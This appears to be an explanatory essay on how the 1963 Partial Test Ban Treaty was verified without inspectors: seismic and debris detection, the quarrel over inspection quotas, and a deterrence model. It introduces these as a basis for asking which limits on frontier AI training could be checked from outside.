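# Why quickly concluded arms control agreements covered only what could be verified without inspectors, and which AI limits could be checked the same way

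## Verification, national technical means and the claim to be tested

In arms control agreements, states promise to limit their weapons or military activities, and each party needs a way to tell whether the others are complying. Some agreements admit foreign inspectors, while others rely on what each government can observe from outside the other's borders. In the summer of 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded two agreements that involved no inspectors. One set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The other, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Britain also signed, banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground.

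One explanation for the modest scope of these arms control agreements is haste. According to this argument, governments that want an agreement soon after a scare settle for what they can check without entering each other's territory, because inspections take too long to negotiate. If so, governments rushing to limit the largest AI systems might also have to choose limits that outsiders can check. The events of 1963 provide evidence both for and against this explanation.

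### Verification and monitoring

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement, and monitoring means gathering that evidence. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, places monitoring second in a chain of five components. The first is the treaty's language, which defines what analysts look for. Monitoring systems then collect data, analysts sort the data and compare sources, and political leaders evaluate the result. If the leaders conclude that the other side has broken the agreement, they must decide how to respond, usually starting by asking for an explanation.

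Woolf describes the evaluation as essentially political. The evidence almost always leaves some doubt, and someone has to decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters. US governments have therefore called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if they might miss lesser ones. Whether a limit "can be verified without inspectors" depends partly on instruments and partly on how much doubt a government will accept. In 1962, for example, Soviet and American officials drew opposite conclusions about underground tests from much the same seismology.

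Treaty language can also make monitoring easier. Woolf gives the example of a rule that all restricted forces must stay in specified places. Such a rule does not itself limit any weapon, but it means that any restricted forces found elsewhere are evidence of a violation.

A state can gather the evidence from outside or inside the other state's territory. From outside, it can use its own satellites, radars, seismometers, air samplers and listening equipment, which diplomats now call national technical means. Gathering evidence inside requires on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place within the inspected state. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, explained the purpose of such visits in the test ban talks. Seismic stations would report a tremor, and a limited number of inspections would settle whether an earthquake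 or an explosion had caused it.

Woolf also counts sensors placed inside the other country as on-site inspection. For the test ban, it is better to treat people and instruments as separate categories, because the negotiators did. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the idea of automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil in September 1962, he presented them as control without men.

Inspection is more intrusive than monitoring from outside, and it also exists only where a treaty creates it. Governments must first agree how many visits there will be, who may go, where, at how much notice and with what equipment. By contrast, states run their satellites and seismometers whether or not they have a treaty, as Woolf points out, because they want the intelligence anyway. President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion in 1949 on the basis of American detection alone, with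 no agreement in force. A treaty that relies on existing instruments therefore leaves much less to negotiate, which makes a link between speed and narrow scope plausible.

### The name "national technical means"

The phrase "national technical means" first appeared in a treaty in 1972, in the US–Soviet agreement limiting anti-ballistic missile systems, although the practice is older. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a study of verification by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists five US–Soviet agreements of the 1970s that used the phrase and notes that none of them defined it. American officials did not want to reveal their secret systems, and they worried that any system missing from a list would lose the treaty's protection. American negotiators also thought that Moscow was unwilling to recognise US listening posts in third countries.

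Protection for national technical means was new in 1972. In the agreement on offensive missiles signed alongside the anti-missile treaty, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, each side promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment to impede them. The 1963 treaty contains no such promise.

Negotiators in the early 1960s used other terms for the same thing. Khrushchev wrote of "national means of detecting nuclear explosions" in a letter of 28 September 1962 (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*). In Geneva that March, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin spoke of "national systems of detection" and "national control" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Fourth Meeting*, 1962). He contrasted these with the "international control" that the Western powers wanted, which he considered a cover for espionage. "Control" in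 these documents usually means what is now called verification.

Monitoring without inspectors was itself disputed at first. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory in 1960 and initially treated satellite photography as the same offence. It stopped objecting in 1963, without negotiation or explanation. SIPRI notes that the change came soon after the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments were anxious to reduce tension, but thinks the most likely reason is that Soviet officials had realised how useful their own satellites would be.

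The same chapter suggests that satellites also won acceptance because they were hard to thwart. Stopping one meant attacking it, and hiding from it took elaborate and unreliable camouflage. Monitoring from outside a country is useful only to the extent that it is hard to evade. Telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, was easier to hide. American antennas could pick it up, but the Soviet Union could encrypt it with little effort, and began to do so in the mid-1970s.

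### The treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty has only five articles. Its original parties are the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, but any state may join, and 126 states now belong to it. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) forbids parties to carry out any nuclear explosion, weapon test or otherwise, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, or to help anyone else do so. Negotiators called this kind of agreement a three-environment ban.

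Underground explosions remain lawful provided they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. The preamble states that the parties intend to end all tests eventually. The treaty has no expiry date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

None of the Partial Test Ban Treaty's five articles deals with verification, and the treaty creates no inspectorate, monitoring network or complaints procedure. NTI's summary, *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*, records the understanding that each party may check compliance by its own national technical means. Kennedy (1963) presented this as a strength in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, telling Americans that the treaty prohibited "only those tests that we ourselves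 can police".

The dates are as follows.

| 1963 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Talks open in Moscow |
| 25 July | The three delegations initial the text |
| 5 August | The three governments sign the treaty in Moscow |
| 24 September | The US Senate gives its consent |
| 10 October | The treaty enters into force |

### The claim, in a strong and a weak version

The claim has three parts: governments concluded these agreements quickly, did so after a crisis, and narrowed their scope to what each side could see from outside. All three appear to fit the summer of 1963, but whether they do depends on the starting date one chooses.

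The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in eleven days of talks in Moscow, almost five years after they opened test ban talks in Geneva in 1958. The treaty was in force within three months of the first Moscow meeting.

It is hard to show that the Cuban missile crisis led to the treaty, which was initialled nine months after the crisis ended. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that private talks on inspections and seismic stations collapsed in the meantime, on 31 January 1963. Even if the crisis prompted the July agreement, it did not keep the January talks from failing.

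"Cut" is the most ambiguous of the three words. The treaty was narrower than the ban on all tests that each side professed to want, but not narrower than the limited bans that, as Kennedy reminded his audience, the Western powers had proposed in 1959, 1961 and 1962. It also banned tests in deep space, although Kennedy conceded in the same address that a test millions of miles from the earth might go undetected. He argued that the United States could build a system to find such tests if it ever needed one, and that a violator would gain little from them.

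These facts could be used to support two different claims. The strong claim is that the need for speed caused the narrow scope. On this account, leaders wanted an agreement while the political mood favored one, and they dropped inspection because it would have taken too long to settle. The weak claim is only that speed, crisis and narrow scope occurred together, for whatever reason.

The strong version can be tested. If haste was the cause, the negotiators should have been ready to accept inspection with more time, agreements that the same rivals reached slowly should contain inspections, and the narrow option should become attractive only once time is short. Some of this already looks doubtful. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) took two and a half years and still ended in agreements without inspectors, and Khrushchev was discussing a three-environment ban with Kennedy weeks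 before the Cuban crisis began.

The weak version is much easier to satisfy, and it is compatible with several different explanations. The narrow scope may have made the speed possible, because little remained to argue about once inspection was excluded. If the Soviet government would not admit inspectors on terms the West could accept, any treaty it signed would have had to do without them, however long the negotiations took. Military interests may also have mattered, since a treaty that still allowed underground testing let both sides keep developing their arsenals. There are also few cases to test the claim against. The test ban and the hotline came from the same two governments in the same summer, so they hardly count as independent observations.

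These explanations lead to different advice. If negotiators left out inspections because they were in a hurry, anyone who wants inspections in a future agreement should work out the details before a crisis arrives. If agreements were quick because they were narrow, a government in a hurry does well to pick a limit that outsiders can already observe. And if the obstacle was a refusal to admit foreigners, more time would not have helped, and negotiators should look for a form of checking that the reluctant side can tolerate.

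### How companies make a frontier AI model

Applying this to AI requires knowing what could be observed. Frontier models, which are among the most capable AI systems of their day, are made using specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, large buildings with heavy electricity supplies and cooling equipment. Analysts commonly state a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

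A training run is the computation that produces a model. The chips process a vast body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. A run can last weeks or months. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token of data, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would complete the run in about five weeks.

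Training produces a file of numbers that fits on ordinary storage drives. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but a popular model produces a great many answers, and the same chips can do both training and inference. The two also overlap, because developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, and generating those attempts is inference.

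A government could try to limit chips, data centres, training runs or the uses of the finished model. A limit on training could ban runs above a set number of FLOP, or require developers to declare them, much as a test ban can set a ceiling in kilotons. But a training run takes place inside a building, so it is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion in the open air.

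## How nuclear tests were detected from outside a country, and why underground tests were the hard case

A nuclear explosion in the open air is easy to detect from abroad because several kinds of evidence travel beyond the country's borders. By 1958 the United States was collecting this evidence with stations around the Soviet Union and aircraft patrolling outside its borders. According to a secret report sent to the US National Security Council with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958), the network had by then recognised 48 Soviet tests. The Air Force office that ran it expected to detect at least nine in ten explosions of 10 kilotons or more on the ground or in the lower atmosphere. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) The office expected to detect underground explosions of that size just as reliably, but it could not tell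 whether they were nuclear.

Sensors that detected an explosion in the air could usually identify it as well. Underground tests were harder to identify because they had to be told apart from the Soviet Union's many earthquakes. Shea's *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff* explains that in the years after 1963, American sensors picked up hundreds of Soviet seismic events a year, of which a dozen or so were nuclear tests.

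### Signals that cross a border

Explosions in the atmosphere produce radioactive debris, which the wind carries abroad. American aircraft from Japan, Alaska and England flew across the winds coming out of the Soviet Union and drew air through filter papers. Laboratories searched the papers for short-lived radioactive substances, which decay too quickly to be left over from old tests. One of these, molybdenum-99, loses half its activity every 2.7 days, but a laboratory could still measure it in a tiny sample after ten days.

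Only fresh debris could prove that an explosion was nuclear. Analysts could confuse it only with debris from another recent test, so the method would improve the longer a ban lasted. But collecting debris took days. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, CIA official Scoville's account of the 1958 talks on detection, puts the wait at two to five days for aircraft and five to twenty for collectors on the ground. Aircraft could also miss the cloud altogether. After one three-kiloton American test, a flight over Washington at 40,000 feet found debris, while flights at 10,000 and 20,000 feet between Bermuda and Washington found none. Debris was the only evidence for five of the 48 Soviet tests, but aircraft found none from four others.

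The blast also sends out a pressure wave, too low in pitch for people to hear. Each American acoustic station had four microphones at the corners of a square six to ten miles wide, and the order in which the wave reached them gave its direction. The stations could reliably detect a 40-kiloton explosion from about 4,600 kilometres away, and with several bearings analysts could place it to within about 100 miles. Wind raised the background noise by day, and high-altitude winds carried the wave better towards the east in winter and the west in summer. Meteors and volcanic eruptions occasionally produce similar waves. Sound travels much further in the sea, where instruments can detect even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away, though undersea disturbances can resemble them.

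Gamma rays from an explosion on or above the ground also set off a pulse of radio waves. Distant stations could time this pulse to within a twentieth of a second, but lightning gives off a very similar pulse, and beyond about 1,000 kilometres the two were hard to tell apart. Because the stations recorded millions of lightning flashes, American analysts searched the radio records only after they had an approximate time from another method. The exact time was still useful, because the delay between the radio pulse and the blast wave's arrival at the ground showed how high the bomb had exploded.

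High above the atmosphere there is little air to carry sound or hold debris. Satellites could in principle detect gamma rays and neutrons from explosions hundreds of thousands of kilometres away, but in 1958 nobody knew enough about background cosmic radiation, and a tester might shield the bomb. Ground stations could help detect explosions at high altitude. Such an explosion disturbs the electrically charged upper atmosphere and shifts the timing of long-distance radio signals, according to the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963). A solar flare has the same effect, but over minutes rather than about a ten-thousandth of a second.

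William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators in 1962 that all but small tests in the atmosphere could be detected from outside the Soviet Union, and that underwater tests were reasonably easy to detect (quoted in Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). Tests in space were difficult to detect at some altitudes, he said, but an inspection system on Soviet soil would improve matters "only modestly". The United States therefore lost little information by giving up inspection in these three environments, which are the ones the 1963 treaty covers.

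### Underground explosions and earthquakes

A bomb buried deeply enough releases no debris, no radio pulse and no recognisable sound, so detecting it from outside the country depends on seismic waves, the vibrations that travel through the earth. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. According to Lay's report, there was no radioactivity on the surface afterwards, and the fallen rocks and cracks looked like those from a small earthquake.

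Seismic waves travel a long way. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the talks written by a seismologist and a US defence official, describes how the strength of the fastest waves, called P-waves, varies with distance. They are strong within about 1,000 kilometres of the source, weak or absent between 1,000 and 2,000, and strong again beyond that, because a layer in the upper mantle scatters the waves away from the surface in the middle range. Stations well outside the Soviet Union could therefore detect an explosion that some closer stations missed.

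The rock around the bomb also affects how small a test can be detected. By 1962 Foster's agency estimated that a system of national seismic stations could detect explosions as small as one kiloton in granite and two kilotons in tuff, the volcanic rock of the Nevada test site, but that in loose alluvium the smallest detectable explosion was about 14 kilotons. These estimates did not cover whether the stations could identify the signal as an explosion.

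To tell explosions from earthquakes, seismologists at first relied on the direction in which the ground began to move. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. One clear downward first movement is enough to show that an event was an earthquake.

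Seismologists could show that an event was an earthquake, but they could not prove that it was an explosion. Even if every station recorded an upward movement, the event might have been an earthquake whose downward movements were too faint to read or fell where there were no stations. As Scoville points out, a government could always say that even a large underground explosion had been an earthquake.

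On-site inspection was supposed to fill this gap, but it would have been difficult. Seismic records could narrow the source to a radius of about five miles. Inspectors would then have to search that area for recently used shafts, excavations or signs of unusual traffic. If their suspicions were strong enough, they might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

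Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out whether a test ban could be monitored. They had data from only one contained underground explosion, Rainier.

The delegations agreed fairly quickly on most of the methods. They found it harder to agree on the size of the network, which depended almost entirely on underground tests. The Western scientists wanted five stations to get a clear reading of the first ground movement from any suspicious event. American physicists calculated that doing this for 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested designing the network for five kilotons as a compromise. That reduced the number to between 160 and 170 stations on land, with ten ships,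 and both sides accepted it. Each land station would have had about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of these stations would have been in the Soviet Union.

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the experts expected the network to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Scoville's account makes clear that the second figure was mainly about identification. The network's posts would recognise 90 per cent of earthquakes of that size as earthquakes, and so rule them out as suspected tests. The posts would also detect one-kiloton underground explosions, but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes.

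The remaining tenth came to 20 events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Any of these might lead to a request for inspection, and Scoville thought inspectors should also visit a random selection of smaller events. The Soviet delegation accepted inspection in principle, but the conference did not settle who could order a visit.

In the bargaining, the Soviet scientists kept pressing for a network sensitive to one kiloton, and resisted only the measures that would bring foreigners and aircraft into the country. Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a system it could evade, but Scoville concluded that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed the Western suggestion of a higher limit.

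### The American data that made the problem look worse

Within about four months, new test data put the conference's numbers in doubt. The United States ran the Hardtack II tests in Nevada in October 1958, and two of the underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave usable seismic records. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records officials' reaction to the results that December. The seismic waves were only about 60 per cent as strong as scientists had predicted from Rainier data, and the first movement was harder to make out at long distances.

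The weaker waves greatly increased the number of suspicious events, because a five-kiloton explosion would resemble a smaller earthquake than previously thought, and small earthquakes are far more common than big ones. Seismologists advising the government concluded that what the experts had said about five-kiloton explosions was true only of explosions of about 20 kilotons. Early in 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

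This estimate was badly wrong. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the number for the Soviet Union and China was approximately zero. Romney had made three errors, all of which made the problem look harder. He assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more (magnitude is a logarithmic measure of an earthquake's size), while the modern figure is about 7,500. He underestimated the proposed network's ability to detect small events. He also used a conversion from magnitude to explosive size that did not hold at other test sites.

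The Soviet delegation complained at the time that the American seismometers were not the model specified in Geneva, though this made little difference. It also objected that the Americans had averaged in readings from the band where P-waves are weak, which lowered the apparent size of the explosions. Richards and Zavales consider this second criticism more serious.

The American pessimists were right that the direction of first movement was a very unreliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes. On a real record the wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, and nobody can say whether it began by going up or down. But they were wrong to assume that no other method would do better. Surface waves, which spread along the ground, are much stronger from an earthquake than from an explosion with P-waves of the same size. One team compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions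 and found that the surface waves from most of the earthquakes were five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. The team published this in June 1963, a month before the Moscow talks opened, which was too late to affect them.

In 1963, countries could not identify underground tests from a distance. But Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody ever built the Geneva network.

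The limits of detection had already shaped American thinking about what a treaty should cover. In December 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed banning only tests that were "detectable and identifiable", beginning with those in the atmosphere. The proposal came nearly four years before the Cuban missile crisis, so the idea did not come from the rush to reach an agreement afterward.

### The big hole

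While the two governments argued over the new data, Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised the more troubling possibility that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which produces much of the seismic signal. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300.

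If he was right, a test well above five kilotons could look like one far too small for the Geneva network to identify or even detect. More inspectors would not have helped much, since they can only visit events the instruments have detected. Opponents of a test ban in Washington treated the theory as conclusive, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. Hans Bethe, the physicist who presented it in Geneva with Latter, favoured a ban himself. He later recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned". They conceded the theory was valid but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

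The secret report from Bethe's advisory panel, the one that Lay passed on, had already raised the idea in an appendix on concealment. The appendix mentions cavities, suggests a reduction by a factor of about ten, and warns that excavation would be costly and perhaps impossible for larger explosions. Edward Teller, the most prominent scientific opponent of a ban, had wrongly complained that the panel ignored deliberate evasion in early 1958.

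Later estimates lay between the two. An official panel in March 1959 also settled on a factor of about ten. American experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the theory but reduced the signal by a factor of less than 300, and Romney still used a factor of 200 in his 1963 testimony.

It was unclear whether a state could do this in secret. The United States planned a decoupling experiment with a cavity for an explosion of only a tenth of a kiloton, and in 1962 expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity, even though it had no need to hide the work. Richards and Zavales conclude that the method is much less practical than people imagined in 1963. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Sykes and Evernden, 1982) went further and argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even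 against extreme attempts at evasion. In 1963, however, nobody had refuted the theory of decoupling, and the negotiators had very little practical experience to weigh against it.

### What a few inspections could catch

If stations cannot identify every event, inspectors can visit a sample of the rest. Suppose 100 seismic events a year on Soviet territory remain unidentified, some of them are secret nuclear tests, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. The table uses three quotas from the talks: 20 visits a year, the usual American figure at the start of the 1960s; seven, the American position by early 1963; and three, the most Moscow ever offered.

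| Visits a year | Chance of visiting a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

The second column is the number of visits divided by 100. The third is easiest to calculate from the chance of missing all five tests. With seven visits, 93 of the 100 events go uninspected. The chance that all five tests are among those 93 is 93/100 × 92/99 × 91/98 × 90/97 × 89/96, or about 69 per cent, which leaves a 31 per cent chance of visiting at least one.

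The calculation assumes that the stations detected all the tests, that the inspectors had no reason to prefer one event to another, and that a visit to a test site always produces proof. It also assumes 100 unidentified events, close to the number American officials had in mind when they settled on 20 visits. Burr and Montford trace that quota to the idea of sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified events on Soviet territory.

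By 1963, better records had cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from about 600 a year to 170. According to the FAS newsletter, witnesses at congressional hearings that March said that national stations could definitely identify 20 of these as earthquakes and would have some evidence that another 75 were earthquakes. That left 75 unidentified. If one of those 75 were a secret test, seven visits would have about a 9 per cent chance of reaching it, and if five were, about a 40 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

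The odds were much better for larger tests. American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more, which they then thought corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons or more. If inspectors concentrated on those, seven visits would cover at least half of them in most years. Whether seven was enough depended on how small a test the United States was worried about.

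Inspectors would also have favoured the more suspicious tremors. A tremor is more suspicious in a region without earthquakes than in an active one, and less suspicious if it is far out under deep water. Other intelligence could have narrowed the list further. The automatic stations that Khrushchev had accepted would have helped too, and estimates of how much they would improve identification ranged from 15 to 60 per cent.

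On-site inspections were far from certain to produce proof of a test. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, written in 1963, staff officer Colonel W. Y. Smith told General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that catching a violation took four steps. The stations had to detect the test, the inspectors had to select it from among the other events, the area they searched had to include the site, and they had to find the evidence there. The chance of success was the product of the four probabilities. Using figures from a Pentagon paper, Smith calculated a chance of one in 100 with five inspections a year on fairly conservative assumptions, and three in 100 with six on fairly liberal ones.

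If inspectors who visited the site of a secret test had a one-in-three chance of finding proof, seven visits among 75 seismic events would expose a single test only about 3 per cent of the time. Smith thought the American public would find such odds unconvincing. He preferred a ban with no policing, backed by readiness to resume testing, to a badly inspected one that made people complacent.

Supporters of inspection thought it could deter cheating without catching every test. Scoville had argued in 1958 that a government testing in secret could never feel safe if any tremor might bring a visit. Developing a weapon also often takes more than one test. In letters that the FAS newsletter reprinted, Adrian Fisher defended the Kennedy administration's proposals, and Senator Thomas Dodd attacked them. By Dodd's account, Fisher admitted that a single test might escape detection but thought that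 the United States would probably detect a series. Dodd replied that a probability was not a guarantee. To guarantee detection, inspectors would have had to visit the site of every unidentified event, rather than a random selection, and find the evidence each time.

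## The dispute over inspections and the treaty that avoided it

Since nobody expected inspectors to visit every unexplained tremor, the negotiators had to agree on how many visits a year would be enough. They argued about the number for more than three years, then signed a treaty that did not require inspections.

### The numbers, from twenty to none

The earliest quarrels were about who would run the inspections. When the Geneva talks opened in late 1958, the Soviet delegation wanted what amounted to a veto over each visit and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the monitoring posts. It dropped the demand for a veto for a time but was insisting on one again by mid-1961. Moscow regarded inspection as a cover for spying, and it had some grounds. Burr and Montford show that American officials hoped inspection would also open up Soviet society to what President Eisenhower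 called "qualified observers".

In the spring of 1960, after eighteen months of slow negotiation, the three governments nevertheless came close to a treaty with inspections. They agreed to ban all but small underground tests, and to suspend those under a moratorium. Their leaders, who were due to meet in Paris in May, still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. James Goodby, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, thinks the incident ended any remaining chance of an agreement under Eisenhower.

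The United States then usually proposed 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union usually proposed three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying. He also wanted three officials, not a single administrator, to head the detection system. He said the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party".

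From late 1958 the nuclear powers in the talks refrained from testing under an informal moratorium, with no inspectors. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how doubts about verification and pressure at home to resume testing hampered the talks throughout. The moratorium collapsed when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Soviet negotiators then insisted on national means of detection alone, and by the end of the year Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of three inspections a year. By the summer of 1962 the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, thought it useless to haggle over the number of inspections with a government that kept refusing any.

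Some of the bargaining was for show. That spring, Moscow refused a British plan with fewer inspections. Kennedy had considered going along with the plan because he was fairly sure that Moscow would refuse it and take the blame.

The Cuban missile crisis brought inspections back into the talks. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. The agency's own history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968), calls this a political concession.

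Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had twice spoken informally with the Soviet Deputy Foreign Minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side thought he had suggested two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in regions without earthquakes, and his aide confirmed his account. The confusion may have begun with that "two". Kennedy corrected the figure, but Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower one.

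On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections and seven unmanned seismic stations per country. The Soviet government would accept at most two or three inspections and three stations. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them.

| Date | American position, visits a year | Soviet position, visits a year |
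|---|---|---|
| Around 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | 7, with Kennedy open to 6 or 5 | 2–3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Not pressed | None |

The difference had shrunk to two or three visits a year, but a compromise on the number would not have completed the treaty, because the governments also disagreed about the number of unmanned stations and the procedures for a visit. Burr and Montford attribute the failure of the talks after the Cuban crisis to the dispute over procedures. An irritated Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection were trying to bring spies into his country.

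### The conversation of 15 July 1963

Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, and Lord Hailsham, a British minister, met Khrushchev in Moscow on the afternoon of 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev announced near the start that the Soviet Union would accept no inspections, not even the two or three it had accepted before. Khrushchev still wanted a ban on all tests and would allow unmanned stations, but he considered inspection "outdated". Arguments about how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them therefore no longer mattered. He said that a three-environment ban involved no inspection and that he was ready to sign one.

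Harriman assured Khrushchev that the United States did not intend to use inspections to spy. Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon in the room alone, and said he would not trust such a cat. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch it. Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

Neither visitor resisted. Harriman said that Kennedy preferred a total ban but that he saw no value in a long argument, and Hailsham said much the same on behalf of his prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Hailsham suggested that scientists from the three countries meet to plan research on national detection systems, but Khrushchev turned this down too, since underground tests were no longer under discussion.

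Harriman's telegram shows that Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer of inspections at the first meeting, before anyone discussed the treaty's text. The ACDA history instead puts the withdrawal after the treaty was signed, which would mean that the West rushed into a narrow treaty while inspections were still on offer.

Khrushchev did appeal to speed, saying that going back over underground tests would only prolong the talks because both sides would repeat what they had been saying for years. But his reason for refusing inspectors was espionage, and he had given it when nobody was in a hurry.

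At the same meeting, Khrushchev also proposed control posts at railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads to give warning of a surprise attack, and offered to accept Western inspectors there if the West accepted Soviet ones. Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, and Khrushchev said no. Such a network would surely have taken longer to negotiate than a few visits to earthquake sites. It may have appealed to Khrushchev because both governments would know in advance where the inspectors were going, whereas inspectors investigating a suspicious tremor might need to go anywhere.

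The delegations agreed on the text in ten days and initialled it on 25 July. Khrushchev had handed over a short Soviet draft, and Harriman had given him copies of the draft the United States and Britain had presented on 27 August 1962. On 17 July the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in exchange the Soviet side accepted one allowing withdrawal. The Soviet Foreign Minister, Andrei Gromyko, eventually agreed that the treaty need not wait for the non-aggression pact his government wanted.

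### What inspectors might have seen

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general explanation for refusals like Khrushchev's. They argue that the access that proves compliance can also show a rival where the targets are, how good the weapons are and how weak the defences are. A state may therefore keep every promise and still have good reason to keep inspectors out. They use this to explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and a state can always prove compliance by letting its rival look everywhere.

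Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, an attempt to cheat succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. The attempt costs *k*, success would be worth *G*, and the agreement creates a benefit *S* that a cheater loses if found out. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the agreement can deter cheating if

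[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. A successful attempt always ends the agreement because the new weapons become known, while a failed attempt ends it only if the watcher notices. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and costs 2, success is worth 100, and the agreement is worth 20. The right side is then 8 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so the watcher must be able to detect at least one failed attempt in three. If its own instruments can do that, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors or other help from the watched state. If not, they need an open deal, in which the watched state's cooperation raises τ.

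Monitoring can also reveal so much that the state doing it would gain more by attacking or out-arming the other than by keeping the agreement. If monitoring reaches that point before it is good enough to deter cheating, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman do not analyse the test ban in detail, but it fits their theory well. Each side's own instruments were good enough to verify a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water without inspectors. The United States did not trust its instruments to detect underground tests, so it wanted at least five inspections, and Khrushchev would never accept more than three.

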